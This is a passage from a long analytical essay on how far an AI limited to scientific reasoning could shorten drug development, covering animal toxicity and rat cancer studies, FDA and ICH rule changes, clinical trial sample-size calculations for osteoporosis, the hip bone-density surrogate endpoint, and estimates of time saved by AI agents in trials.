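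A few of these rules depend on how people behave. Under certain conditions, up to 150 women who could become pregnant may take a drug for up to three months before the full embryo studies are finished. The FDA justifies this limit with the pregnancy rate in past phase 3 trials, which was below 0.1 per cent per menstrual cycle. At that rate, 150 women would be expected to have fewer than 0.45 pregnancies over three cycles (150 × 3 × 0.001). The rate reflects how carefully trial participants use contraception, so this is a mixed task.

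Drugs that act on the brain may also need tests of whether people would abuse them. Companies usually run these tests in rodents, checking whether the animals learn to dose themselves and whether they go through withdrawal. A science-only AI could compare the drug's chemistry with that of known drugs of abuse, but it could not predict the abuse itself.

### Which studies hold up a drug

Nobody can take the first dose until the earliest animal studies are complete, so a delay in these studies delays the drug's development. The six-month and nine-month studies can run alongside the early trials. A company can often start a long trial with three months of data from both species. However, it needs results from the longer studies before it keeps patients on the drug beyond three months, so a late animal study can stall the trial.

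The two-year rat study takes the longest but does not normally delay a drug's application. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the timetable from the industry's side. A company books a laboratory at least a year ahead, and dosing takes two years. Pathologists then examine more than 40 tissues from each of 500 to 700 rats, at least 20,000 in all, and this work and the report can take another year or longer. The whole process can last four years, but companies schedule it alongside the human trials so that the application does not have to wait for it. Avoiding the study therefore spares the rats and saves money, but usually saves little or no elapsed time. Software that reads the tissue slides faster also usually saves little or no elapsed time.

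The exception is a drug with short phase 3 trials. Suppose a company has just received its six-month rat results and could finish the two-year study, including planning and reporting, in 48 months. It could instead ask regulators to accept a prediction, wait four months for their decision, and start the rat study only if they refuse.

| What the company does | Can apply if trials end in month 60 | Can apply if trials end in month 42 |
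|---|---|---|
| Runs the rat study at once | Month 60 | Month 48 |
| Asks, and every regulator agrees | Month 60 | Month 42 |
| Asks, and one regulator refuses | Month 60 | Month 52 |

The prediction changes the date only when the trials are short, bringing it forward by six months or pushing it back by four. The company could reduce the delay by booking a laboratory while it waits for regulators to answer. If it wants to sell its drug in several regions, a refusal from any one of their regulators forces it to run the study. Partly for this reason, Vahle and colleagues asked for regulators to answer within three to four months.

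The result of a rat study can also delay a drug. In 1998, rats given Forteo, an osteoporosis drug from Eli Lilly, developed bone cancer, and Lilly halted its human trials. Long studies in monkeys then indicated that the cancer was specific to rodents, whose skeletons keep growing throughout life. The FDA approved the drug in 2002 with restrictions, which it relaxed only in 2020, after studies of patients found no added risk. A convincing calculation in 1998 that human bone would respond differently from rat bone might have shortened the halt. But regulators would have had to believe it, and even the monkey studies did not persuade them to approve the drug without restrictions.

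### Forecasting the rat study while the rats were alive

ICH began revising its cancer-testing guideline in 2012, after drug companies had reviewed past data on 182 compounds and found that the result of the two-year rat study could often have been predicted. Of the drugs that had caused no suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, no hormonal disturbance and no DNA damage, 82 per cent caused no tumours in the two-year study. But this was an easy test, because the people choosing the warning signs could already see which drugs had caused tumours. The ICH group therefore asked companies to predict the results of two-year studies before they knew them.

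Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, report the results on behalf of the regulators. Each company wrote an assessment of its own drug, predicted the outcome of the rat study and judged whether the study was worth running. It had to finish within the first 18 months of dosing, a limit that the organisers later cut to 14, and it could not use interim results. The assessments drew on six kinds of evidence:

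- what the drug's target does in the body, and whether similar drugs had caused tumours;
- what else the drug binds to;
- tissue changes in animals, above all in the six-month rat study;
- signs of hormonal disturbance;
- damage to DNA;
- effects on the immune system.

Most of this comes from studies that companies run anyway. The American, European and Japanese regulators reviewed each assessment independently, and the Canadian and Swiss regulators joined partway through. Reviewers did not know which company or drug was involved. When a rat study ended, they classified its outcome before looking at the matching prediction.

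Companies submitted 49 assessments. The organisers excluded one because it contained interim rat data, and the final reports for three others never arrived, which left 45. The table sorts these by the category the regulators chose. Where the regulators disagreed, the table counts a drug in category 3a or 3b if at least one of them accepted the company's proposal of that category.

| Category | Drugs | No tumours in rats | Unclear | Tumours in rats |
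|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: uncertain, so the rat study is worth running | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3a: tumours likely in rats, by a route that does not matter in people | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3b: tumours unlikely in either | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The predictions of safety were fairly accurate. Only one of the 12 drugs in category 3b clearly caused tumours, though always guessing "no clear tumours" would have been right for 32 of all 45 drugs, or 71 per cent. The predictions of harm were much less accurate. Only four of the 12 drugs in category 3a produced the expected kind of result, and some tumours appeared in unexpected places. In one case the company expected tumours in the liver and in one type of thyroid cell, but the rats developed leukaemia and tumours of a different type of thyroid cell. An earlier retrospective study of 289 drugs had reported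 a 98 per cent success rate in predicting which ones cause cancer in rats.

These errors did not change the regulators' view of the risk to people, because the unexpected tumours in category 3a appeared at very high doses or by routes that they considered irrelevant to people. This is reasonable, since the rat study is meant to protect patients, but it makes the method harder to test. The study did not measure whether the drugs cause cancer in people, so the final standard was the regulators' own judgement.

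Case #122 was a more serious miss. The company had put the drug in category 3b and at least one regulator had agreed, but the rats then developed cancer of the uterus at exposures not far above those of patients. In the six-month study, rats on the same doses had much heavier uteruses than normal, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised this as a sign of cancer risk. They now know to look for it. A science-only AI that had read every past rat study might have spotted the link sooner, but only if enough of those studies had run to the end. If regulators had accepted a prediction in place of the cancer study, the cancers in these rats would not have been found.

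### Disagreements and the 27 per cent

Companies proposed category 3a or 3b for 31 drugs. Regulators all rejected the proposal for seven of these drugs, split on 12, and all accepted it for the other 12. Since one refusal is enough to require the rat study, Bourcier and colleagues counted the study as avoidable only for those last 12 drugs, which are 27 per cent of the 45.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies chose which drugs to submit, and the organisers particularly encouraged drugs in categories 3a and 3b, so the share among all new drugs may be lower. But many of the regulators' objections concerned missing information. Companies had little chance to supply it during the study, and little reason to, because they had to run the rat study anyway. In ordinary use, they could do more experiments and try again.

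The experts also disagreed about the finished rat studies. Companies classed 31 of them as negative and 14 as positive. Regulators classed 24 as negative, 13 as positive and eight as unclear; companies had reported seven of those eight as negative. Training a predictor on such studies would mean using classifications that experts dispute.

### Ten years to change one guideline

Someone who already has the animal data can make one of these predictions without any lab work. Making the prediction and having a regulator review it, in the four months that companies would allow, would together take about a thirtieth of the time that ICH took to change its rule.

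The group published its proposal in August 2013 and collected assessments until December 2017. It then waited until the end of 2020 for the remaining rat studies and their reports. ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022) dates the draft for public comment to 10 May 2021 and adoption to 4 August 2022. The FDA issued the American version that November, according to the Federal Register (2022).

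A perfect predictor in 2012 would not have shortened this process much. The organisers spent more than four years gathering volunteers and another three waiting for results, and even a perfect predictor would have needed proof. They might have saved several years by testing predictions on finished rat studies that companies had never published. But they also wanted to see whether regulators would agree with one another about drugs still in development, and old studies are a poorer test of that. The ten years of work at least don't have to be repeated, since any company can now use the new route.

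### How machine-learning predictors work

People made the predictions in the ICH study, and according to Vahle and colleagues, none of the assessments used the newer computational methods. A typical machine-learning predictor converts a drug's structure into a list of chemical fragments or a graph of atoms and bonds. Its developers train a neural network on compounds with known test results, such as whether each one kills liver cells. The network adjusts its weights until its outputs match those results, and then estimates the probability of that result for a new compound. Older programs rely on structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists know to be dangerous.

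This approach suits some kinds of toxicity better than others. A compound that damages DNA often does so through a chemical reaction that researchers can predict from its structure. FDA's *New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, an overview of non-animal testing, lists guidance from 2018 that lets companies use computer predictions to assess whether impurities in a drug cause mutations. Cancer is harder to predict because a drug can cause it in many ways, including by affecting hormones, repeatedly injuring a tissue or weakening the immune system. Most of these depend on what the drug does in the body over months.

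Shortly before the ICH revision began, FDA chemists ran prediction software on the more than 200 compounds in the companies' look-back analysis. They found no convincing reason to add its predictions to the other evidence. That software is well over a decade old, so their finding is weak evidence of what current AI could do. In 2024, Vahle and colleagues wrote that neither companies nor regulators broadly accepted computer predictions of cancer, apart from those based on certain kinds of DNA damage.

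A shortage of data may limit newer networks too. Bacterial tests are cheap, and a laboratory can run thousands. A two-year rat study tests one drug, and the largest collection that Bourcier and colleagues cite covers 289. Running many more of these studies would take years. An AI that understood the biology well enough to reason from mechanisms would need fewer examples, which is perhaps the best hope for a science-only AI here.

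Developers test a predictor on compounds held out of its training data. If they hold out a random tenth of their collection, most of the test compounds will have close chemical relatives in the training data, and the predictor can score well by recognising the family. Holding out whole families is closer to the situation of a company with a truly new drug, because the predictor has to apply what it learned to unfamiliar chemistry. Accuracy is usually lower on this test.

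The human experts in the ICH study had a similar problem with new biology. Twelve of the 45 drugs acted on targets that no earlier drug had used. The regulators unanimously agreed that the rat study was unnecessary for two of those 12, compared with ten of the other 33. The evidence for one of the two included an earlier rat study of a similar compound that the company had abandoned. The sample is small, but predictions seem to be least persuasive for the most novel drugs.

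A toxicity predictor can score well on held-out compounds and still be unfit to replace a study. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, and a predictor correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group. It flags 45 toxic compounds and 95 safe ones, and misses five toxic ones. A chemist choosing which molecules to make can accept these errors, because discarding 95 good candidates does little harm and later tests will probably catch the five toxic ones. A regulator who relied on the predictor instead of those tests would let the five through.

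Companies already send FDA a good deal of computational evidence. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that computer methods made up 49 per cent of the non-animal methods in 15 years of submissions, but it gives no figures for how often the computer methods predicted toxicity correctly.

### What FDA has accepted since April 2025

In April 2025, the FDA published a roadmap for replacing animal tests. It had good reason to doubt their reliability. Many drugs pass animal tests and then fail in people, and the tests can also miss serious dangers. In 2006, six healthy volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412 that had caused no harm to monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. All six had a violent immune reaction, and some spent months in intensive care. The antibody's target works differently in monkeys, and laboratories can now detect this kind of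 danger with human blood cells.

FDA began with antibodies. For conditions other than cancer, companies had usually dosed monkeys for six months. Under a draft guidance of December 2025, FDA would accept three months if the company adds an assessment of all the other evidence about risk, which may include computer models. FDA estimates that a typical antibody programme takes up to nine years, costs $650 million to $750 million, and uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each. The primates therefore account for about 1 per cent of the cost at most. Cutting three months from nine years would save less than 3 per cent of the time, and only if a human trial was waiting for the result. FDA expects shorter timelines but has not reported a measured saving.

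AIM-NASH, the first AI tool that FDA has qualified for drug development, scores liver biopsies and does not predict toxicity. FDA qualified it on 8 December 2025, which means that companies can rely on it for a stated purpose. The biopsies come from patients in trials for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists review each image and accept or reject the tool's score (FDA, 2025). In FDA's validation evidence, pathologists who used the tool matched an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it. EMA, the European regulator, has also qualified it. FDA (2026) counts the tool among the achievements of its first year of reducing animal testing, although it takes over work that pathologists did on human tissue.

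For toxicity predictors, the more relevant step is FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a draft guidance from March. The draft says developers should define exactly what they want to use a method for, show that it is relevant to human biology, document its technical performance and show that it helps FDA make a decision. Where an established test exists, they should show that the new method characterises risk at least as well. FDA will consider a method that isn't fully validated, but only alongside the other evidence about the drug. So a company could submit a science-only AI's forecast today as part of its evidence.

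Most of the technical detail in the draft concerns cell cultures and organ chips, small devices that keep human cells alive in organ-like conditions. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026) suggested that FDA narrow the guidance to such methods because other rules already cover computer models. FDA's examples of toxicity methods now going through one of its qualification programmes are also cell-based, and include chips for liver and kidney damage and a heart-cell test for irregular rhythms.

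In September 2026, the FDA issued a rule to recognise computer models and cell tests in its regulations as forms of safety testing. The FDA notes that the rule does not change the standard of evidence. Congress had already made clear in 2022 that companies could use such data in place of animal studies, so the remaining obstacle is proving that the methods work.

Proof that an alternative is as good as an animal study is scarcest for the longest studies. The FDA has validated alternatives for allergic skin reactions and for impurities that cause mutations, both of which laboratories can test quickly, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to the developing embryo. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) summarises a review by Lei and colleagues, which adds cancer from long-term use and lasting organ damage to these gaps. To show that a forecast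 of these harms is as good as the animal study, a developer needs finished animal studies to compare it with.

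## Designing and running a clinical trial

Once a drug has passed its early animal studies, its developer has to show that it works in people and is acceptably safe. This usually takes a series of trials over about a decade. The statistics behind a trial are mostly calculation, and a science-only AI could probably do them as well as a human statistician. But the developer also has to sign up hospitals, find patients who will take part and wait to see what happens to them.

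### How long each part takes

The median drug took 10 years to get from its first human trial to approval in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), IQVIA's Brian O'Dwyer reports that enrolling a trial's patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps between trials totaled about 17 months per drug in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), and grew by three months in 2025.

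The yearly changes are less certain than the totals. IQVIA's 2025 edition listed the 2024 enrolment time as 15.9 months, and its 2026 edition revised this to 14.9, a change almost as large as the rise after 2024. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) also found that cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before but pushed up the overall enrolment time because they made up a larger share of trials.

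| Part of a trial | Class | Recent length | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mixed task | No figure in IQVIA's summary | Calculation, then discussion with regulators |
| Site contracts and ethics approval | Human-facing task | No figure in IQVIA's summary | Negotiation and committee meetings |
| Recruitment | Human-facing task | 16.3 months | How many patients each hospital can find and persuade |
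| Treatment and follow-up | Physical waiting | 2 to 5 years for osteoporosis drugs tested on fractures | How quickly the disease and the drug act |
| Analysis | Technical task | No figure in IQVIA's summary | Correcting the data, then computing |
| Gaps between trials | Mostly human-facing | About 17 months per drug in 2024 | Decisions about money, staff and the next trial |

A large trial involves contracts with many centres. FREEDOM, a three-year trial of the osteoporosis drug denosumab, ran at 214, according to *The Effect of Three or Six Years of Denosumab Exposure in Women*. Regulation also affects how soon a trial can start. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, whereas American companies also need clearance from the FDA. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, writes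 in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast, though that estimate comes from informal interviews.

O'Dwyer blames the gaps between trials on late decisions about which drugs to continue and on teams that are not ready to start. Unfinished animal studies can also cause some of the delay. A science-only AI could analyse the results of one trial and design the next within days, but the company's managers would still have to decide whether to pay for it.

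### How many fractures a trial needs

Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after the menopause. To test a new drug, researchers traditionally give it to half the women in a trial and a placebo to the other half, then count the fractures in each group. The hazard ratio is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so a ratio of 0.7 means 30 per cent fewer fractures.

The number of fractures the trial needs depends on the hazard ratio (HR) that the researchers want to be able to detect:

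Fractures needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a hazard ratio of 0.7, the formula gives 31.4 ÷ 0.127, or about 247 fractures.

The number of women determines how long the fractures take to accumulate, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of the women on placebo and 0.7 per cent of those on the drug break a bone, an average of 0.85 per cent. Then 10,000 women have 85 fractures a year, and the trial needs about 2.9 years of follow-up.

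| Trial | Fractures needed | Years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 women, hazard ratio 0.7 | 247 | 2.9 |
| 20,000 women, hazard ratio 0.7 | 247 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 women, weaker drug (0.8) | 631 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 women, stronger drug (0.5) | 66 | 0.9 |

The assumed fracture rate affects how large or long a trial must be as much as the drug does. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* lists the rates of fractures outside the spine in 15 past trials. In one of them, FREEDOM, the rates among women without diabetes were 2.3 per cent a year on the drug and 3.0 per cent on placebo, about three times the rates assumed here. Hip fractures are much rarer. Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, pooled data from past trials and counted 10,210 fractures outside the spine among about 122,000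 participants, but only 1,243 hip fractures among about 117,000. A company that wants to show that its drug reduces hip fractures therefore needs a far larger or longer trial.

### Dropout and missed tablets

Designing a trial is a mixed task because the calculation also depends on how many women stop coming and how many keep coming but don't take the drug. In an early trial of Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib, 331 of 399 women (83 per cent) completed the first year, according to *Odanacatib, a New Drug for the Treatment of Osteoporosis*. If the fracture trial lost women at that rate every year and researchers could not trace them, it would take 4.2 years instead of 2.9.

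Missed tablets are worse, because they shrink the difference between the groups. If a fifth of the women on the drug never take it and have the same risk as women on placebo, the hazard ratio rises from 0.7 to 0.76, so the trial needs 417 fractures and takes 4.7 years. The statisticians can't just exclude these women, because those who take their tablets regularly may also eat better or exercise more.

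A science-only AI could not work out either rate by thinking about patients, but it could use rates from earlier trials as plain numbers. Human statisticians largely do the same. This is probably good enough when the new trial resembles the old ones, but it works less well when patients have to do something different, such as taking a tablet every day instead of having an injection every six months. In that case the researchers can start with a guess, measure the real rate during the first months and recruit more women if they need to. If the trial runs until it reaches 247 fractures, a bad guess about dropout delays the result but does not by itself make it wrong.

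The AI would be less useful for keeping women in the trial, where someone who understands patients might drop an unpleasant test or arrange visits at home. It could use one measured dropout rate for the whole trial, but not a program that predicts from a woman's age, job and side effects whether she will quit. Such a program is a model of human behavior, even if it has learned only from clinical records.

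### Designs that need fewer patients or less time

Statisticians can shorten a trial by making better use of what they know about patients before treatment starts. Some patients would do better than others whatever they took, and this variation hides the drug's effect. If a predictor measured at the start has a correlation ρ with the outcome, adjusting for it reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − ρ². For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as the change in bone density, the number of patients needed in each group is:

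n = 2 × σ² × (1 − ρ²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference the trial should detect. With σ at 4 percentage points and δ at 2, each group needs 63 patients without a predictor and 48 with a predictor whose correlation with the outcome is 0.5. If recruitment runs at a steady pace, needing a quarter fewer patients would cut about four months from the typical enrolment time of 16.3 months, but it would not shorten the follow-up.

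A science-only AI could build such a predictor from scans, blood tests and genes. The regulator would not have to trust it much, because patients are assigned to the drug at random. If the statisticians fix the predictor in advance and it turns out to be useless, the trial gains nothing from adjusting for it. The regulator could therefore accept it much more easily than a toxicity forecast that replaces an animal study.

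The gain is smaller for fractures, because they are rare and depend partly on who happens to fall. Predictions can also help by showing which women have the weakest bones. A trial that recruited only women with twice the usual fracture risk would need half the follow-up. But researchers would have to screen more women to find them, and the result might not apply to anyone at lower risk.

An adaptive design lets researchers change a trial partway through under rules they set in advance. Suppose they plan one check after 124 fractures, halfway to the total. Testing at the halfway point as well as at the end raises the chance of a false positive, so they have to require a stronger result at the first check. Under a common rule, they would stop only if the observed hazard ratio was about 0.6 or lower. The chance of stopping early is about 20 per cent for a drug with a true ratio of 0.7 and about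 86 per cent for one with a true ratio of 0.5. Early stopping therefore helps most when the drug is better than the researchers assumed. A company can also plan a phase 2 trial that continues directly into phase 3, which removes one of the gaps between trials.

Bayesian designs combine the new data with earlier evidence. If past trials provide as much information about the placebo group as n₀ extra patients would, the variance of that group's average falls from σ² ÷ n to σ² ÷ (n + n₀). With earlier evidence worth 100 patients, the company can recruit 100 fewer people for the placebo group. It is difficult to decide how much the old evidence is worth. In the 15 osteoporosis trials, the rate of fractures outside the spine among women without diabetes on placebo ranged from 1.8 to 6.0 per cent a year, partly because the trials recruited different kinds of women. Given that range, a regulator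 may not let a company replace many new patients with data from past trials.

### Measuring bone density instead of fractures

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone mineral density, which doctors measure with a low-dose X-ray scan. Every woman in the trial has a density reading, but only a few have a fracture, so measuring density provides much more information per woman.

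To justify the switch, researchers need to show that drugs which increase density more also prevent more fractures. Vilaca and colleagues tested this on 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they plotted the drug's effect on fractures against its effect on hip density, then fitted a line to the points. The line's r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction that density accounts for. They also calculated a threshold, the smallest advantage in density over placebo from which they could confidently predict fewer fractures.

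| Fracture type | r² after 12 months | r² after 24 months | Threshold at 12 months | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84% | 1.43% |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.16% | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.76% | 3.07% |

One suggested standard for a good surrogate is an r² above 0.65. Bone density at 24 months meets this standard for spine fractures but not for hip fractures, the most dangerous kind. The estimates are imprecise because each uses at most 21 trials. For spine fractures at 24 months, the 95 per cent confidence interval for r² runs from 0.33 to 0.84.

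In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) checked how large a trial has to be if it measures bone density instead of fractures. They repeatedly drew small simulated trials from the data of large real ones and compared each simulated trial's density result with the real trial's fracture result. Agreement levelled off at about 500 women. Above that size, at least 90 per cent of the simulated trials matched the real result for nine of the 11 real trials with data on spine fractures.

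A density trial saves follow-up time, and its smaller size also saves recruitment time. If each site recruits three women a month, a density trial of 750 women at 30 sites would take about 8 months to recruit, while a fracture trial of 10,000 women at 214 sites, as many as FREEDOM used, would take about 16.

| | Fractures | Density at 24 months | Density at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 750 | 750 |
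| Recruitment | 16 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| First woman enrolled to last result needed | 43 months | 32 months | 20 months |

(In the fracture trial, women who join early can have fractures while others are still joining, so the total is less than recruitment plus 2.9 years. The table ignores dropout.)

If the trial measures bone density at 24 months instead of fractures, it needs 93 per cent fewer women but takes only about a quarter less time. The larger benefit may be the lower cost. IFP, a think tank that wants faster trials, estimates in *Proxy Praxis* that density trials could cost less than $100 million, compared with $500 million or more for a fracture trial. Some drugs that companies would otherwise never have tested might therefore reach patients.

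Bone density can also be a misleading guide to fracture risk. In the 1990s, researchers found that fluoride made bones denser but did not prevent fractures, because it changed the mineral and left the bone brittle. A science-only AI might identify other drugs with this problem by modelling how they affect bone material. It could also simulate patients' skeletons, which requires modelling their bodies but not their behaviour. *Statistical Properties of a Virtual Cohort for In Silico Trials* describes a set of virtual patients, generated from anatomical data, for this kind of work.

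A smaller trial also reveals less about safety. If none of n patients on a drug suffers a particular harm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. That rules out harms more common than about 1 in 1,700 when 5,000 women take the drug, but only those more common than 1 in 125 when 375 do. Odanacatib raised hip density by 4.1 per cent over two years in its early trial and later prevented fractures in a trial of more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it because a safety analysis found that it increased the risk of stroke. A trial of 750 women could easily have missed that increase.

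### Why approval of the endpoint took 12 years

On 19 December 2025, the FDA qualified the 24-month percentage change in total hip bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint (FDA, 2025). Companies can now use it in place of fractures in phase 3 trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. In *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, Kawaguchi (2026) notes that the decision concerns average differences between groups and does not mean that one woman's density reading predicts whether she will break a bone. Kawaguchi adds that a drug that works in a truly new way may need additional evidence.

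The project behind the decision, called SABRE, began in 2013. It did not have to invent a measurement, since doctors had used density scans since the 1980s, and it did not have to run any new trials. IFP's account and the announcements of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) show where the time went:

| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | Finding, negotiating for and combining data on more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials |
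| 2018 to November 2023 | Publishing the analysis and taking it through the successive submissions FDA requires |
| November 2023 to December 2025 | FDA's review of the full submission |

Gathering the data was slow because many companies and research groups owned it. Some datasets had changed hands in mergers, and lawyers had to agree on terms for each transfer. In March 2024, FDA told the team to expect a ruling within 10 months (ASBMR, 2024), but the ruling took almost 21 months.

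SABRE was also short of money. It raised about $2 million in more than a decade, much less than a single fracture trial costs. Any company could use the endpoint once FDA qualified it, so none had much reason to pay for the work. Several of the academics who led the project did so alongside their other jobs. One of them, Dennis Black, told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the project.

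The researchers had to convert readings from three makes of scanner to a common scale and apply the same definition of a fracture to every trial. A science-only AI could have helped with both of these technical tasks and run the final analysis almost at once. It could not have persuaded a company's lawyers to release the data or hurried the FDA's reviewers. Perhaps it could have saved a year or two of the 12, though nobody has measured this.

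The next surrogate may be harder to validate, because density was an unusually easy case. An AI might find a promising new marker in a week, but researchers can only validate it with many finished trials that recorded both the marker and the outcome, and if no such trials exist, someone has to run them.

In July 2025, according to IFP, FDA allowed the small company Entera Bio to use density in a phase 3 trial of EB613 without waiting for the qualification. EB613 is a tablet form of the active ingredient in Forteo, the injection that caused bone cancer in rats. Entera Bio (2026) then proposed measuring density in 750 women after 12 months instead of 24, and in June 2026 it reported positive feedback from FDA. The company plans to start the trial in late 2026 and have results in the second half of 2028, which is close to the 20 months in the calculation above. Entera Bio can rely on more than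 20 years of experience with Forteo, so its timetable may not apply to a new kind of drug.

### Whether better drugs would make trials faster

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take one year. Teslo replied that Amodei had confused a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A company can be almost certain that its drug works and still have to recruit patients and follow them for years.

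Osteoporosis is Teslo's best evidence that confidence in a drug does not make its trials short. Researchers can imitate the disease in rats by removing their ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug predicts women's response well. In phase 3, osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 57.8 per cent for drugs across all diseases. Yet osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. Teslo counts only two drugs still in late-stage development for the disease and blames mainly the cost of the trials.

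Teslo also argues that AI needs data from people to design better drugs. Most of its current training data in this field comes from cells and animals, which often don't predict how a drug will work in people. Early trials produce the missing data, so slow trials also delay progress in the AI meant to speed them up.

But the formula for fractures gives Amodei a better argument than Teslo allows, because a trial's success and speed both depend on how strong the drug's effect is. A trial of a drug that halves the fracture rate needs 66 fractures instead of 247, so 10,000 women would produce enough in about 11 months. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccines went from first human doses to emergency authorisation in less than a year. They worked very well, and the infection was so common that cases accumulated quickly. Governments also paid companies to overlap steps they would normally take in sequence. A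 company confident in its drug could pay for some of that overlap itself.

The argument weakens once a good treatment exists, because better drugs can make later trials slower. Doctors are reluctant to give women at high risk a placebo when they could have a drug that works, so a trial may have to compare the new drug with an old one. Suppose the old drug cuts fractures by 30 per cent and the new one by 50 per cent. The hazard ratio between them is 0.71, so the trial needs 278 fractures. These accumulate more slowly because both groups are taking an effective drug, and the trial takes 4.6 years. A trial of the same new drug against a placebo would have taken 11 months.

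A trial also has to last long enough to show what a drug does over time. However strong a drug's effect, a one-year trial can't show whether it remains safe for people who take it for decades. One-year trials seem plausible for powerful drugs against diseases that progress quickly, especially those without a good treatment. They are much less plausible for slow diseases unless regulators accept a surrogate endpoint.

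Early results fit Teslo's distinction, though they do not settle the dispute about future drugs. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75 per cent of drugs that small companies developed with AI have recently succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher share than for comparable drugs developed without it. In phase 2, they succeeded about as often as other drugs. Roland found no sign yet that AI had made development faster overall, and the group of AI-assisted drugs was small.

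A higher success rate would be valuable even if each medicine took just as long to arrive. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. If AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines.

### What AI saves in running a trial

In August 2026, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated how much time an AI agent could save in cancer drug development. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* and the trade publication GEN both reported a saving of about 10 weeks. *New Tufts CSDD Analysis Finds AI Agents Can Deliver* (2026), an announcement by Medable, which makes the agent, reported about 18 weeks. The larger figure fits the component savings that GEN and Medable both report, which are 109 to 119 days from faster enrolment and about two weeks from closing the trial's database sooner.

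The estimate comes from a financial model, not from a comparison of trials with and without the agent. Medable supplied figures for the time saved and the agent's cost, and Tufts combined them with its own data on cancer trials to calculate what finishing sooner would be worth. The figures that matter most for elapsed time therefore come from a company that benefits if they are large. The two organisations planned to publish a detailed paper later in the year. Medable's Pamela Tenaerts told PharmaVoice that they had not modelled diseases other than cancer.

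Even a saving of 18 weeks is only about 3 per cent of a ten-year programme. Nearly 90 per cent of that saving comes from enrolment, which depends on dealing with people. The agent helps the staff who monitor hospitals during a trial by reviewing data, asking hospitals for missing values and drafting emails, and a person checks most of its work. A science-only AI could find the missing values and prepare the database, which account for perhaps the other two weeks, but it would be poorly suited to writing to a busy hospital that has stopped recruiting.

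Better design offers a different kind of savings, some of which could be larger. The table compares them, but they overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Change | Where the time comes from | Approximate saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring agent | Recruitment | 3.6 to 3.9 months | Medable's data in Tufts' model |
| AI monitoring agent | Paperwork and data checks | 2 weeks | Medable's data in Tufts' model |
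| Predictor with a correlation of 0.5 | Design: a quarter fewer patients | 4 months | Calculation from average enrolment time |
| Hip density at 24 months | Design, after FDA's acceptance | 10 months | Osteoporosis example |
| Hip density at 12 months | Design, after FDA's acceptance | 22 months | Osteoporosis example |

Other companies promise larger time savings from administrative work. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Formation Bio, which buys promising drugs and tests them itself, claims to cut the length of a trial by up to half. The company uses AI for recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis but does not change the treatment period. Medable's long-term goal, according to HIT Consultant's *Medable Launches Agent Studio the First Agentic AI Platform for Life Sciences* (2025), is to start a study in one day, recruit its patients in another and then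 run it for a year.

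## Checking that a new drug or chip can be manufactured

After a trial shows that a drug works in a few thousand patients, the company has to make millions of doses that match the ones in the trial. Manufacturability analysis means testing, on paper or in simulation, whether a factory can make a design repeatedly, within tolerance and at an acceptable cost. Chip designers do nearly all of this analysis on computers before any chip is made. Drug companies can also calculate a lot, but they still have to store finished doses and see how they age.

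### From a flask to a factory

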